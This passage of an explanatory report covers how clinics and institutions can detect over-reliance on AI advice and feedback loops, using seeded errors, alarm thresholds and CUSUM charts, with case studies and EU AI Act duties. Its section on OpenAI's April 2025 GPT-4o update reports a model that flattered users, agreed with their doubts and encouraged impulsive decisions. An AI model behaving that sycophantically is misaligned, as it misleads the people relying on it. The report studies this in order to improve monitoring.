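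The double wedge needs many participants. A trial with 12 monthly steps needs at least 24 people to put one on each schedule, and many more for a precise answer. In simulations of automation bias, the double wedge needed more than about 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation when reliance grew strongly, and more than about 3,700 when it grew weakly. A single clinic would do better to assign each radiologist to use the AI either always or never. This estimates the global effect more efficiently but can't separate the other three effects. If colleagues influence each other's opinion of the AI, a hospital group may have to randomise whole sites.

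The double wedge also assumes that the AI stays fixed, so it measures changes in people but not the effects of retraining. Wang and Baiocchi suggest future work on the case where people and the algorithm adapt to each other. Until someone develops a design for that case, the clinic can combine a trial of its radiologists with the comparison described earlier between a model trained on its reports and one trained on blind labels.

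### Withholding good advice and showing bad advice

A holdout is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the AI helps, because the patients in it may lose nothing. Once good evidence shows that it helps, the clinic can still collect unaided readings by hiding the AI's output until the radiologist has signed a provisional report, then showing it to her before the report goes out. This is a weaker test than a true holdout, because she may read less carefully if she knows she will see the output later, but it gives her a chance to catch a tumour she missed.

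Knowingly showing a doctor wrong advice is harder to justify for a live patient than for an archived case. Archived cases remove most of the risk, because the patient already has a diagnosis and nobody will act on the new report. They also avoid a problem with projected images, where a false mark on a live scan could draw the radiologist's attention away from a real tumour. The software should still intercept every seeded report before it reaches a patient's record. It should also keep those reports out of the training data, or the test would train the AI on the errors it was meant to detect.

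Some risk to other patients remains. A radiologist who has just accepted a false mark may distrust a correct one on the next scan, and if seeded tumours are frequent she may call back more healthy people, as the false alarms in Chen and Howe's experiments suggest. Telling her the right answer promptly should help, but it also makes her more alert, which changes what the next seeded case measures. The clinic can tell staff that seeded cases exist without revealing which ones they are. Chen and Howe told their participants about the seeded images because they thought a real clinic couldn't deceive professional radiologists.

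Injected noise raises a similar question. Chamandy and colleagues describe adding it secretly, which is easier to defend for advertising than for medical risk scores. A hospital could tell its doctors that scores carry a random error of up to two points. If doctors start treatment at a score of 60, the noise can change the decision only for patients within about two points of 60, and the case for treating them should be finely balanced anyway. Excluding those patients would be safer still, but the test could then no longer detect the feedback loop if scores affect treatment only by crossing the cut-off.

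## Setting the alarm threshold

A clinic that measures how often its radiologists accept wrong AI recommendations must decide how high that rate can get before it acts. A lower threshold detects more over-reliance but produces more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how common over-reliance is, how serious a missed problem is compared with a false alarm, and how much evidence the clinic can collect.

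### Rare problems and false alarms

Suppose a hospital group employs 200 radiologists, 10 of whom over-rely on the AI. Its test for over-reliance flags 80% of those who over-rely (the sensitivity) and 10% of those who don't (the false alarm rate). A stricter threshold lowers the sensitivity to 60% and the false alarm rate to 2%.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliant radiologists flagged (of 10) | 8 | 6 |
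| Over-reliant radiologists missed | 2 | 4 |
| Other radiologists flagged (of 190) | 19 | about 4 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 30% | 61% |

With the lenient threshold, most alarms are false, although the test classifies about 90% of the radiologists correctly. The test flags 80% of the radiologists who over-rely on the AI and 10% of those who don't, but the second group is so much larger that it produces more alarms. If two of the 200 radiologists over-relied, only 7% of the alarms would be correct.

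The group won't know exactly how many people over-rely, but it can estimate the number roughly by pooling the results of blind re-reviews. It should update the estimate from time to time, because if a training course halves the number of people who over-rely, a larger share of the alarms will be false even though the test hasn't changed.

### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that a particular radiologist over-relies, given all the evidence about her. If the group acts, it risks wasting effort on someone who is doing nothing wrong, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it doesn't act, the expected cost is p × C(miss), where C(miss) is the harm that acting would have prevented, minus the cost of acting. Acting is the cheaper choice when the second cost is larger than the first, which gives the rule

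act if p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the group should act when p exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. It should therefore review a radiologist's work even when she is very probably doing nothing wrong.

Before any test, each radiologist in this group has a 5% probability of over-relying. That is just above 4.8%, so with these costs and no test, the group should review all 200. The lenient test is valuable mainly because it identifies radiologists the group doesn't need to review. Two of the 173 it doesn't flag over-rely, so the probability for each of the 173 falls to 1.2%, which is below 4.8%.

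The group can use the same weights for false alarms and misses to choose between the thresholds. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 20, the lenient threshold totals 19 + 40 = 59 and the strict one about 84, so the lenient threshold is better. If a miss is only five times as bad as a false alarm, the totals are 29 and 24, and the strict threshold is better. The two are equal when a miss is 7.6 times as bad. Nobody can measure exactly how much harm a missed tumour or an unfair accusation does, but managers may be able to agree on whether a miss is more or less than eight times as bad as a false alarm.

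### More seeded cases

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas collecting more evidence can reduce both. Suppose the group gives each radiologist some cases seeded with wrong recommendations. It considers accepting 20% of them tolerable, because some of the errors are hard to spot, but accepting 50% unacceptable. If the cases are equally hard and independent, the binomial distribution gives the following results.

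| Seeded cases | Alarm at | False alarms (true rate 20%) | Detection (true rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 acceptances | 12.1% | 83% |
| 10 | 5 acceptances | 3.3% | 62% |
| 20 | 8 acceptances | 3.2% | 87% |
| 40 | 14 acceptances | 1.9% | 98% |

Going from 10 cases to 20 raises detection from 62% to 87% with almost no change in false alarms.

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should go off when the probability that a radiologist is over-relying exceeds 4.8%. With 20 cases each, that probability is 1.8% for a radiologist who accepts six wrong recommendations and 6.7% for one who accepts seven, so the alarm should be set at seven.

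| Alarm at | Over-reliant radiologists flagged (of 10) | Others flagged (of 190) | Cheapest if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 acceptances | 9.4 | 16.5 | 20 times as much as a false alarm |
| 8 acceptances | 8.7 | 6.1 | 5 times as much |
| 9 acceptances | 7.5 | 1.9 | the same |

Real radiologists won't fall neatly into two types. One who accepts 35% of wrong recommendations would trigger an alarm set at eight about 40% of the time, and the group would have to decide whether the alarm was justified.

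If the clinic adds one seeded error per 200 scans, collecting 20 cases takes 4,000 scans, or 80 working days for a radiologist who reads 50 a day. If she starts to over-rely on the AI halfway through, she would accept about two of the first ten wrong recommendations and five of the last ten. The total of seven would not trigger an alarm set at eight.

### CUSUM charts

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates the evidence after every case, so the clinic doesn't have to wait for a batch to finish. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, trace the method to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. Manufacturers use it to detect small but persistent changes in a process. For the acceptance rates above, it works like this:

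1. Start the total at 0.
2. When the radiologist accepts a wrong recommendation, add ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916. An acceptance is 2.5 times as likely from someone who over-relies.
3. When she rejects a wrong recommendation, subtract 0.470, because ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.470.
4. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero. Otherwise a long good record would offset a later decline.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen limit.

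With a limit of ln 100, or 4.605, the following radiologist sets off the alarm on her tenth case.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 0 | 0.92 | 1.83 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 3.20 | 2.73 | 3.64 | 4.56 | 5.47 |

A limit of ln 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 cases between false alarms, and a limit of ln 1000 guarantees at least 1,000. *E-detectors* (2022) describes the underlying idea, due to the statistician Gary Lorden. The chart is equivalent to starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as the data since any test began are 100 times as likely under over-reliance as under tolerable performance. If the radiologist's acceptance rate is still 20%, each test has at most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm, so on average at least 100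 tests have to start before one does.

The detection delay depends on how fast the total rises once she starts over-relying. At a 50% acceptance rate, the total rises by an average of 0.5 × 0.916 − 0.5 × 0.470 = 0.223 per case, so it takes about 4.605/0.223 = 21 cases to reach the lower limit and 6.908/0.223 = 31 to reach the higher one. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the best possible delay for any method with the same guarantee grows at this rate, even if the analyst knows both acceptance rates in advance.

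The higher limit cuts the guaranteed rate of false alarms tenfold and lengthens the delay by only about half, or ten seeded cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the AI's errors radiologists accept in that extra time. If the AI is wrong on 2% of scans, the 200 scans between two seeded cases contain four real errors. An over-reliant radiologist accepts two of these, whereas one with a tolerable rate accepts 0.8. Over ten more seeded cases, each over-reliant radiologist therefore produces about 12 more wrong reports than one with a tolerable rate would.

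An average run between false alarms can also be misleading. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a guaranteed average still allows many false alarms to come early. A chart with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each case averages one every 100 cases, but has an 18% chance of raising one in the first 20. A clinic can instead limit the probability of any false alarm over a fixed period, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often lengthens the delay in detecting a real change.

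*KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool for clinical risk models, was tested in 48 simulated runs across 16 diseases, and each run contained an artificial change for the chart to detect. Doubling the alarm limit reduced false alarms from 59 to 11, while the number of runs in which the chart detected the change fell only from 41 to 38. The average delay before detection rose from about 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring windows. With the lower limit, all 59 false alarms came from 11 runs and the other 37 had none, so the average of ten windows between false alarms described few runs well.

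The chart is also designed to detect an increase of a particular size in the share of wrong recommendations that the radiologist accepts. Its total tends to rise only if that share is above about 34%, so the chart would be very slow to detect an increase from 20% to 35%. The clinic should choose the smallest increase it needs to detect quickly and set the two rates to match.

The tolerable rate should also stay fixed. Franck and colleagues explain that quality engineers take this baseline from a target or from early data, while software that detects changes in data streams mostly uses the average of all observations so far. If the baseline were a running average, a radiologist who slowly became more deferential would raise it.

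### Repeated looks and many radiologists

If a clinic repeats a test with a 5% false alarm rate and acts on the first positive result, its overall chance of a false alarm is higher than 5%. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) measured this in a simulation of a risk model whose predictions stayed accurate. Testing the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level gave a false alarm in 21% of runs. Lowering the level to 0.5% per test reduced this to 3%. If each 5% test had used only new data, the tests would have been independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm would have been 40%.

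The correction requires the clinic to decide in advance how many times it will check the data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, which makes such planning unlikely. A CUSUM doesn't need this correction because its limit already allows for a check after every case.

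Monitoring many people causes a similar problem. If the hospital group gives all its radiologists 20 seeded cases each and sets the alarm at eight acceptances, it can expect six false alarms per round. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, it would have to raise the threshold to 12 acceptances, but it would then detect only 25% of the radiologists who over-rely, instead of 87%.

A more sensible goal is to limit the share of alarms that are false (the false discovery rate). Raising the threshold from eight acceptances to nine cuts this share from about 41% to about 20%. The group can choose the share its reviewers have time to handle.

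CUSUM limits need the same adjustment. If each of the 190 radiologists with tolerable rates reads 20 seeded cases a year, together they read 3,800. A limit of ln 100 could produce up to about 38 false alarms a year, and a limit of ln 1000 up to about four. The number of false alarms grows further if the group keeps a separate chart for each kind of scan.

A department can keep a single chart for all its radiologists alongside the individual ones. Seeded cases accumulate much faster on it, so it would quickly show a change that affected everyone, such as a new screen layout that made the AI's marks harder to dismiss. But it could fail to show one over-reliant radiologist among many careful ones.

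### Matching the response to the evidence

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. Asking a radiologist to read 20 more seeded cases wastes some of her time, while taking the AI away from her could harm patients if she was using it well. The group can therefore apply the cost rule separately to each response. The cost ratios here are only illustrative.

| Response | Cost of acting needlessly : cost of failing to act | Act if the probability exceeds |
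|---|---|---|
| Test again, and keep her recent reports out of the training data for now | 1:20 | 4.8% |
| Reduce her workload and review difficult cases with her | 1:4 | 20% |
| Stop showing her the AI's output | 1:1 | 50% |

A lenient threshold is much more attractive if the flagged radiologists are tested again. The lenient test flagged 27 radiologists, only eight of whom over-relied. If all 27 read 20 new seeded cases and the alarm is set at eight acceptances, the second test will flag about seven of the eight and probably one or none of the other 19. The strict threshold alone found six over-reliant radiologists and raised four false alarms. The second round requires 540 seeded cases, while giving 20 to every radiologist would require 4,000.

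This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the first test wrongly flagged someone because she reads the hardest scans, and her seeded cases are unusually hard too, the second test will probably wrongly flag her too. A different kind of evidence in the second round, such as a blind re-review, reduces this risk.

### Monitoring a risk score that doctors act on

These methods assume that the clinic knows the right answer to every case. A hospital that monitors a risk score often doesn't know it, because doctors treat the patients with high scores, which changes the outcome. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, published in 2022, Jean Feng and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco and the US Food and Drug Administration developed a CUSUM for this situation. Their example is a warning system that predicts whether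 a patient will develop septic shock if she receives only standard care. The hospital can check the prediction only if she doesn't get extra treatment.

A monitor that tracks the overall event rate among untreated patients can raise an alarm even when the model is as accurate as before, because the mix of untreated patients changes as doctors come to trust the score. Suppose half of them have a predicted risk of 10% and half a risk of 40%, so 25% have the event. If doctors begin to treat more high-risk patients, and 90% of those left untreated have a predicted risk of 10%, only 13% will have the event.

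Feng and colleagues instead compare untreated patients who have the same score. If 40% of those with a score of 40% still have the event, the model is still calibrated, however many such patients remain. This comparison gives valid results if either of two assumptions holds:

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same score, the decision to treat has nothing to do with what would have happened without treatment. This fails if doctors pick out the sicker patients by signs that the score doesn't include. The hospital can add recorded information, such as a blood test, to the comparison, but it can't add what nobody wrote down.
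- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may use unrecorded signs, provided that the resulting bias stays the same over time. Suppose the true risk at a given score is 30%, but only 25% of the untreated patients have the event because doctors treat the sickest. If the true risk rises to 40% and the bias is still five points, the rate among the untreated rises to 35%. The monitor has the wrong level but the right increase.

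The chart begins with a set of patients for whom the hospital assumes the model was working normally. For each later untreated patient, it measures how far the outcome departs from what the model's earlier calibration implies. For every possible starting date, it adds up the departures from that date on, and it uses the largest total.

The alarm limit changes as patients arrive. The software simulates many alternative histories with the same patients' scores but no change in calibration, then sets the limit so that only a chosen share of these histories would set off an alarm. Feng and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period in their simulations. The false alarm rate exceeded this target when the initial set of patients was small but met it when the set was large enough. A hospital that has just installed a model should therefore expect extra false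 alarms if it starts monitoring before it has data on enough patients.

### How trust affects detection

Feng and colleagues simulated three levels of trust. With no trust, treatment was unrelated to the score. With calibrated trust, the chance of treatment equalled the predicted risk. With over-trust, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it.

The effect of over-trust on the detection delay depended on which patients the model had begun to misjudge. When the model worsened symmetrically, for both the lowest-risk and highest-risk patients, over-trust made little difference and may even have shortened the delay. When it worsened mainly for high-risk patients, over-trust lengthened the delay substantially. Doctors had treated most of these patients, so few remained in the chart's data.

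Automation bias is hard to detect because the doctors who follow the score most closely leave the monitor with the least evidence about the patients they treat. A lower alarm threshold would help little, since the chart would still include few of these patients. Feng and colleagues suggest training doctors not to over-rely on the model or, where ethical, randomly withholding its recommendations for some patients.

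They also tested what happens when the second assumption fails. In the worst case, doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded sign at the moment the model deteriorated, and the chart's power to detect the change dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model had deteriorated. But a single event could change both the patients' risk and the doctors' behaviour, and the paper's own case study contains a possible example.

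The case study applied the chart to a model trained to predict nausea after surgery, using hospital records from the COVID-19 pandemic. With a 20% false alarm target, the chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had started in May. Possible causes included a different mix of surgical patients, the effects of the virus on their health, and new departmental practices for giving anti-nausea drugs. The new practices could have changed which patients went untreated. No doctor had used the model's predictions, so the study shows that the chart can detect a change in real records but doesn't test it on a real feedback loop.

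### How retraining affects alarms

Retraining the model can delay or prevent an alarm. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, retraining after a large change delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. After a smaller change, the monitoring chart raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, because the updates often corrected the model before enough evidence had built up to trigger one.

If retraining has corrected the model, getting no alarm is good news. The simulations used true outcomes, but a clinic may retrain on reports copied from the AI. A chart that uses the same reports then won't raise an alarm even if the model is still wrong, so the clinic needs an independent reference here too.

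Even with true outcomes, a hospital must keep monitoring data separate from retraining data, or the chart's calculations are no longer valid. When Feng and colleagues retrained the nausea model, they used 40% of the new data for updates and 60% for monitoring. The chart showed no change in calibration, but monitoring began only in October 2020, months after the apparent change in May. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that retraining would have prevented the problem.

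Retraining can also cause alarms when patients haven't changed. In simulations, the alarm rate stayed close to the 10% target with one type of model but was 19% with a more flexible type, because its updates were never perfectly calibrated. These weren't entirely false alarms, since the models did have errors, but a hospital might not have wanted to investigate such small ones.

### Later work on the method

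Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) give a peer-reviewed version of the method in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* and state its assumptions more carefully. They note that the better a model is, the closer each patient's chance of treatment gets to zero or one, which makes deterioration harder to detect.

A broader comparison suggests that the choice of what to monitor can matter as much as the threshold. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital. Doctors could respond to a high predicted risk by scheduling a follow-up appointment. The study compared six procedures, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 time points, and a naive chart that ignored the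 effect of the appointments.

The naive chart raised an alarm fastest when the model deteriorated for all patients, but only because its measure of accuracy had already fallen when doctors began to use the model. In some other situations it was among the slowest. Of the six procedures that accounted for treatment, those that checked for overconfident predictions in any group of patients consistently had the most power. They are also sensitive to small errors present from the start, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the model has got worse.

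Assigning appointments at random sped up detection when the model had deteriorated for patients with an appointment, but slowed it when the deterioration affected patients without one. Without randomisation, most patients had no appointment, so the chart already had plenty of data about them. A hospital should therefore use randomisation to collect data about the choice its doctors rarely make.

Researchers developed related methods in 2025 and 2026 but haven't tested this one in a working hospital. The chart by Franck and colleagues also monitors calibration and uses moving limits, and it requires only the predictions and outcomes, not access to the model. They demonstrate it on a system that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs, where a prediction can't change what is in the picture. The test by Gower-Winter and Krempl checks whether predictions affect outcomes at all, and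 a hospital could use it before deploying a model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, lists the approach by Feng and colleagues among methods for detection and monitoring, but warns that it relies on being able to identify the model's causal effect.

Another approach is to use substitute labels when true outcomes arrive late or not at all. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging AI's predictions. The review cautions that such labels may be wrong. In clinical use, if a radiologist copied an error from the AI, the system would also count it as agreement.

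### Alarm fatigue

The calculations so far assume that somebody investigates every alarm with equal care. But people who receive many false or useless alarms begin to ignore them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from doctors and nurses who receive alerts at work. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts about drug interactions, depending on the health system. It also describes a hospital whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew and redesigned the software, which cut alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept it.

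*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also dismiss the alerts that matter. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled the alarms.

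However, a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be justified or a response to a duplicate message. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood pressure alerts for patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Some probably did, but others may have selected that reason because it was the most convenient.

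The number of alerts also seems to matter less than comparisons of alert counts suggest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. But busy shifts may both produce more alerts and reduce attention, and the nurses rated their own vigilance. Interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* link fatigue to alerts that arrive at the wrong moment or concern someone else's job. Some staff said useless alerts caused them little fatigue because they had stopped relying on them, so a lack of complaints could mean that people are ignoring the alarms.

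A team that investigates over-reliance receives far fewer alarms than a nurse, so these percentages don't transfer directly. But even moderate fatigue could change which threshold is best. The lenient test flags eight of the ten over-reliant radiologists and the strict test flags six. If reviewers investigate every alarm from the strict test properly, they find all six. To find more than six with the lenient test, they would have to investigate more than 75% of its 27 alarms properly. If they investigate only half of them properly, they find four.

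The hospital group should therefore set its threshold partly by how many alarms its reviewers can investigate. It could send only the strongest evidence to a person and have the software respond to weaker evidence by scheduling more seeded cases. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that tiered alerts of this general kind have worked in single-site studies, so it is uncertain how well they would work elsewhere.

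Reviewers can also show automation bias toward the monitor by taking the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. The group can check for this by reviewing a few radiologists who didn't set off an alarm. It can also test the monitor by feeding it artificial records of a radiologist who over-relies on the AI and measuring how long the alarm takes to reach a person.

Another reason to check alarms is that they can be faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that told doctors to verify a patient's medicines but appeared if doctors opened the task before pharmacists had finished their part. Raising a threshold wouldn't fix an alert like that, because the problem is its timing.

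## What investigations of real systems found, and what the law requires to be monitored

In four well-documented cases, the organisation already had a warning sign, such as a review time or a tester's complaint, but used it for another purpose or gave it too little weight. Investigators alleged that people deferred to software in some of these cases and that past outputs shaped later ones in others, which is much harder to prove.

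### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, reviews some claims for routine tests and treatments with a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software flags claims that don't match Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for each procedure, and the flagged claims go to doctors who work as Cigna's medical directors. In a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

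Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

Cigna could already see this from the monthly scorecards it sent its medical directors, which showed the PxDx cases they had cleared. Because the scorecards measured output, a doctor who cleared thousands of cases looked productive. A former executive said he and his colleagues had wondered whether such fast denials were legal, but that the legal department approved the idea.

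Appeals could have shown whether the denials were right, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Before it added a test for nerve damage to the list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that the change would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At a 5% appeal rate, Cigna would learn from appeals about only 890 of the 17,800 denials.

Even an appeal could fail to reveal an error. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it had been necessary.

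ProPublica later reported figures from a congressional committee on Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the public insurance programme for older people. Patients appealed about one in five denials of advance approval for a procedure, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. The 80% figure isn't an error rate for PxDx, because PxDx reviews claims after treatment under other plans and because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

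Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

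That filing answered a lawsuit patients had brought in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members. The plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd held that Cigna couldn't keep this promise by letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't oversee the algorithm at all.

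A judge at this stage has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't confirm the 1.2-second figure. Drozd did examine evidence on one question, and found that three of the six plaintiffs' insurance claims had never gone through PxDx. Patients who receive a denial may not know whether software produced it, so complaints alone are an unreliable way to monitor a particular system.

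In August 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the existing schedule set the trial for November 2027.

Nobody has shown a feedback loop at Cigna. Its staff wrote the list, and nothing in the reporting suggests that past denials change it. The allegation is that doctors deferred to the system, but this deference would be unusual because the former employees described a process that gave doctors nothing to check. Training the doctors to be more sceptical would do little unless Cigna also gave them the files and time to read them.

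### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013, it used a risk classification model to score applications, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that these officials received no information about why the model had given someone a high score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority had found in 2020 that the model used nationality as a risk indicator, which it judged unlawful and discriminatory.

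A review could ruin a family because, for years, the tax authority demanded repayment of the whole allowance even if a parent had made a small mistake or lost a document. It also wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents.

In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. In August, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the same group. Managers didn't follow Palmen's advice, and her memo became public only in 2020, after journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and a few members of parliament had spent years pursuing the story.

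Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court also applied the tax authority's harsh reading of the law, under which parents had to repay everything. Its rulings were therefore not an independent check on that reading, and a repayment order that survived an appeal could reasonably have given an official false reassurance that the original decision was right.

The early warnings concerned the treatment of parents rather than the model's scores. The tax authority noticed the group in Palmen's memo through a fraud investigation of a childminding agency. The model therefore didn't cause all the harm, and a better model would not have prevented the demands for full repayment.

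A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The government promised each affected parent €30,000 and in 2022 acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority. The Data Protection Authority also imposed a fine of €2.75 million.

Besides alleging discrimination, Amnesty argued that the system contained a feedback loop. It described the model as self-learning, with earlier decisions about applications used as examples for later scores. As in the urn model of policing, officials who checked foreign applicants more often would find more mistakes among them, even if Dutch applicants made just as many. The model would then learn to score foreign applicants as riskier.

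The argument is plausible, but it rests on the system's design. To show that the loop made the model worse, an investigator would need to score one fixed set of applications with successive versions of the model and compare the results with a blind review of a random sample. Amnesty didn't have that evidence. The official findings establish that the model discriminated, but it could have done so from its first day, without learning from its own decisions.

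### The Home Office's one-click acceptance

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases staff should consider next and what action to consider, such as removing someone from the country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals and other documents through freedom of information requests, and *The Guardian* reported on them in November 2024.

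According to the manuals for the Home Office's IPIC tool, officials who reject a recommendation must give a written explanation and tick boxes for their reasons. They can accept one without giving a reason, by clicking a button and confirming that the case is up to date on other systems. Privacy International feared that this would encourage officials to rubber-stamp the recommendations. The Home Office replied that IPIC is a rules-based workflow tool and that a caseworker considers every recommendation on its merits.

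The documents show that accepting a recommendation takes less work than rejecting one, but not how often officials accept wrong recommendations. The Home Office would find this hard to investigate from its own records, because they contain written reasons only for cases in which officials disagreed with the tool. An auditor can learn from those reasons what kinds of mistakes officials catch, but not what kinds they miss.

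This case therefore involves an allegation that officials deferred to the system, but no evidence of a feedback loop. If the rules are fixed, as the Home Office's description suggests, officials' decisions don't automatically change later recommendations. A loop could still arise if staff revised the rules using only the recorded rejections, because they would correct only the errors officials had noticed.

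### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users soon posted examples online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained its decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Companies train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer and learns to produce answers that receive higher rewards. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI noted that these ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the new reward and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

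Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figure to support their impression. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

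The trial was weak evidence against the testers' concern because it measured users' approval. If users like flattery, their approval rises because of the fault when a model becomes more flattering, just as copying raises the AI's measured accuracy in the clinic. A better test would have given the model false statements and counted how often it agreed with them.

The testers' doubts could also have justified a short delay without proof that anything was wrong, because the rule for alarms allows a response with little downside when the evidence is weak. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and be prepared to block a release over a model's behaviour even when the metrics looked good.

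Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a demonstrated feedback loop. The model's answers influenced users' ratings, the ratings entered its training, and the training changed its later answers. OpenAI confirmed that the ratings were part of the update. However, it had made several changes at once and didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings. Its account therefore supports the view that the ratings were a cause but doesn't measure how much they contributed. It also covers only one update, so it doesn't show that sycophancy would have kept growing in later versions.

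The problem with GPT-4o came to light within days, whereas Cigna had used its system for more than a decade before the investigation. Millions of people could see GPT-4o's answers and compare them in public, but a Dutch parent or a Cigna patient saw only one decision and couldn't tell from it how the organisation treated everyone else.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties to address both automation bias and feedback loops. Most apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring, credit and public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The vendor is the provider in the clinic example, and the clinic is the deployer.

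| Article | Who must act | Main duties relevant to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that the people who oversee it can remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or override it |
| 15 | Provider | If the system keeps learning after release, eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs |
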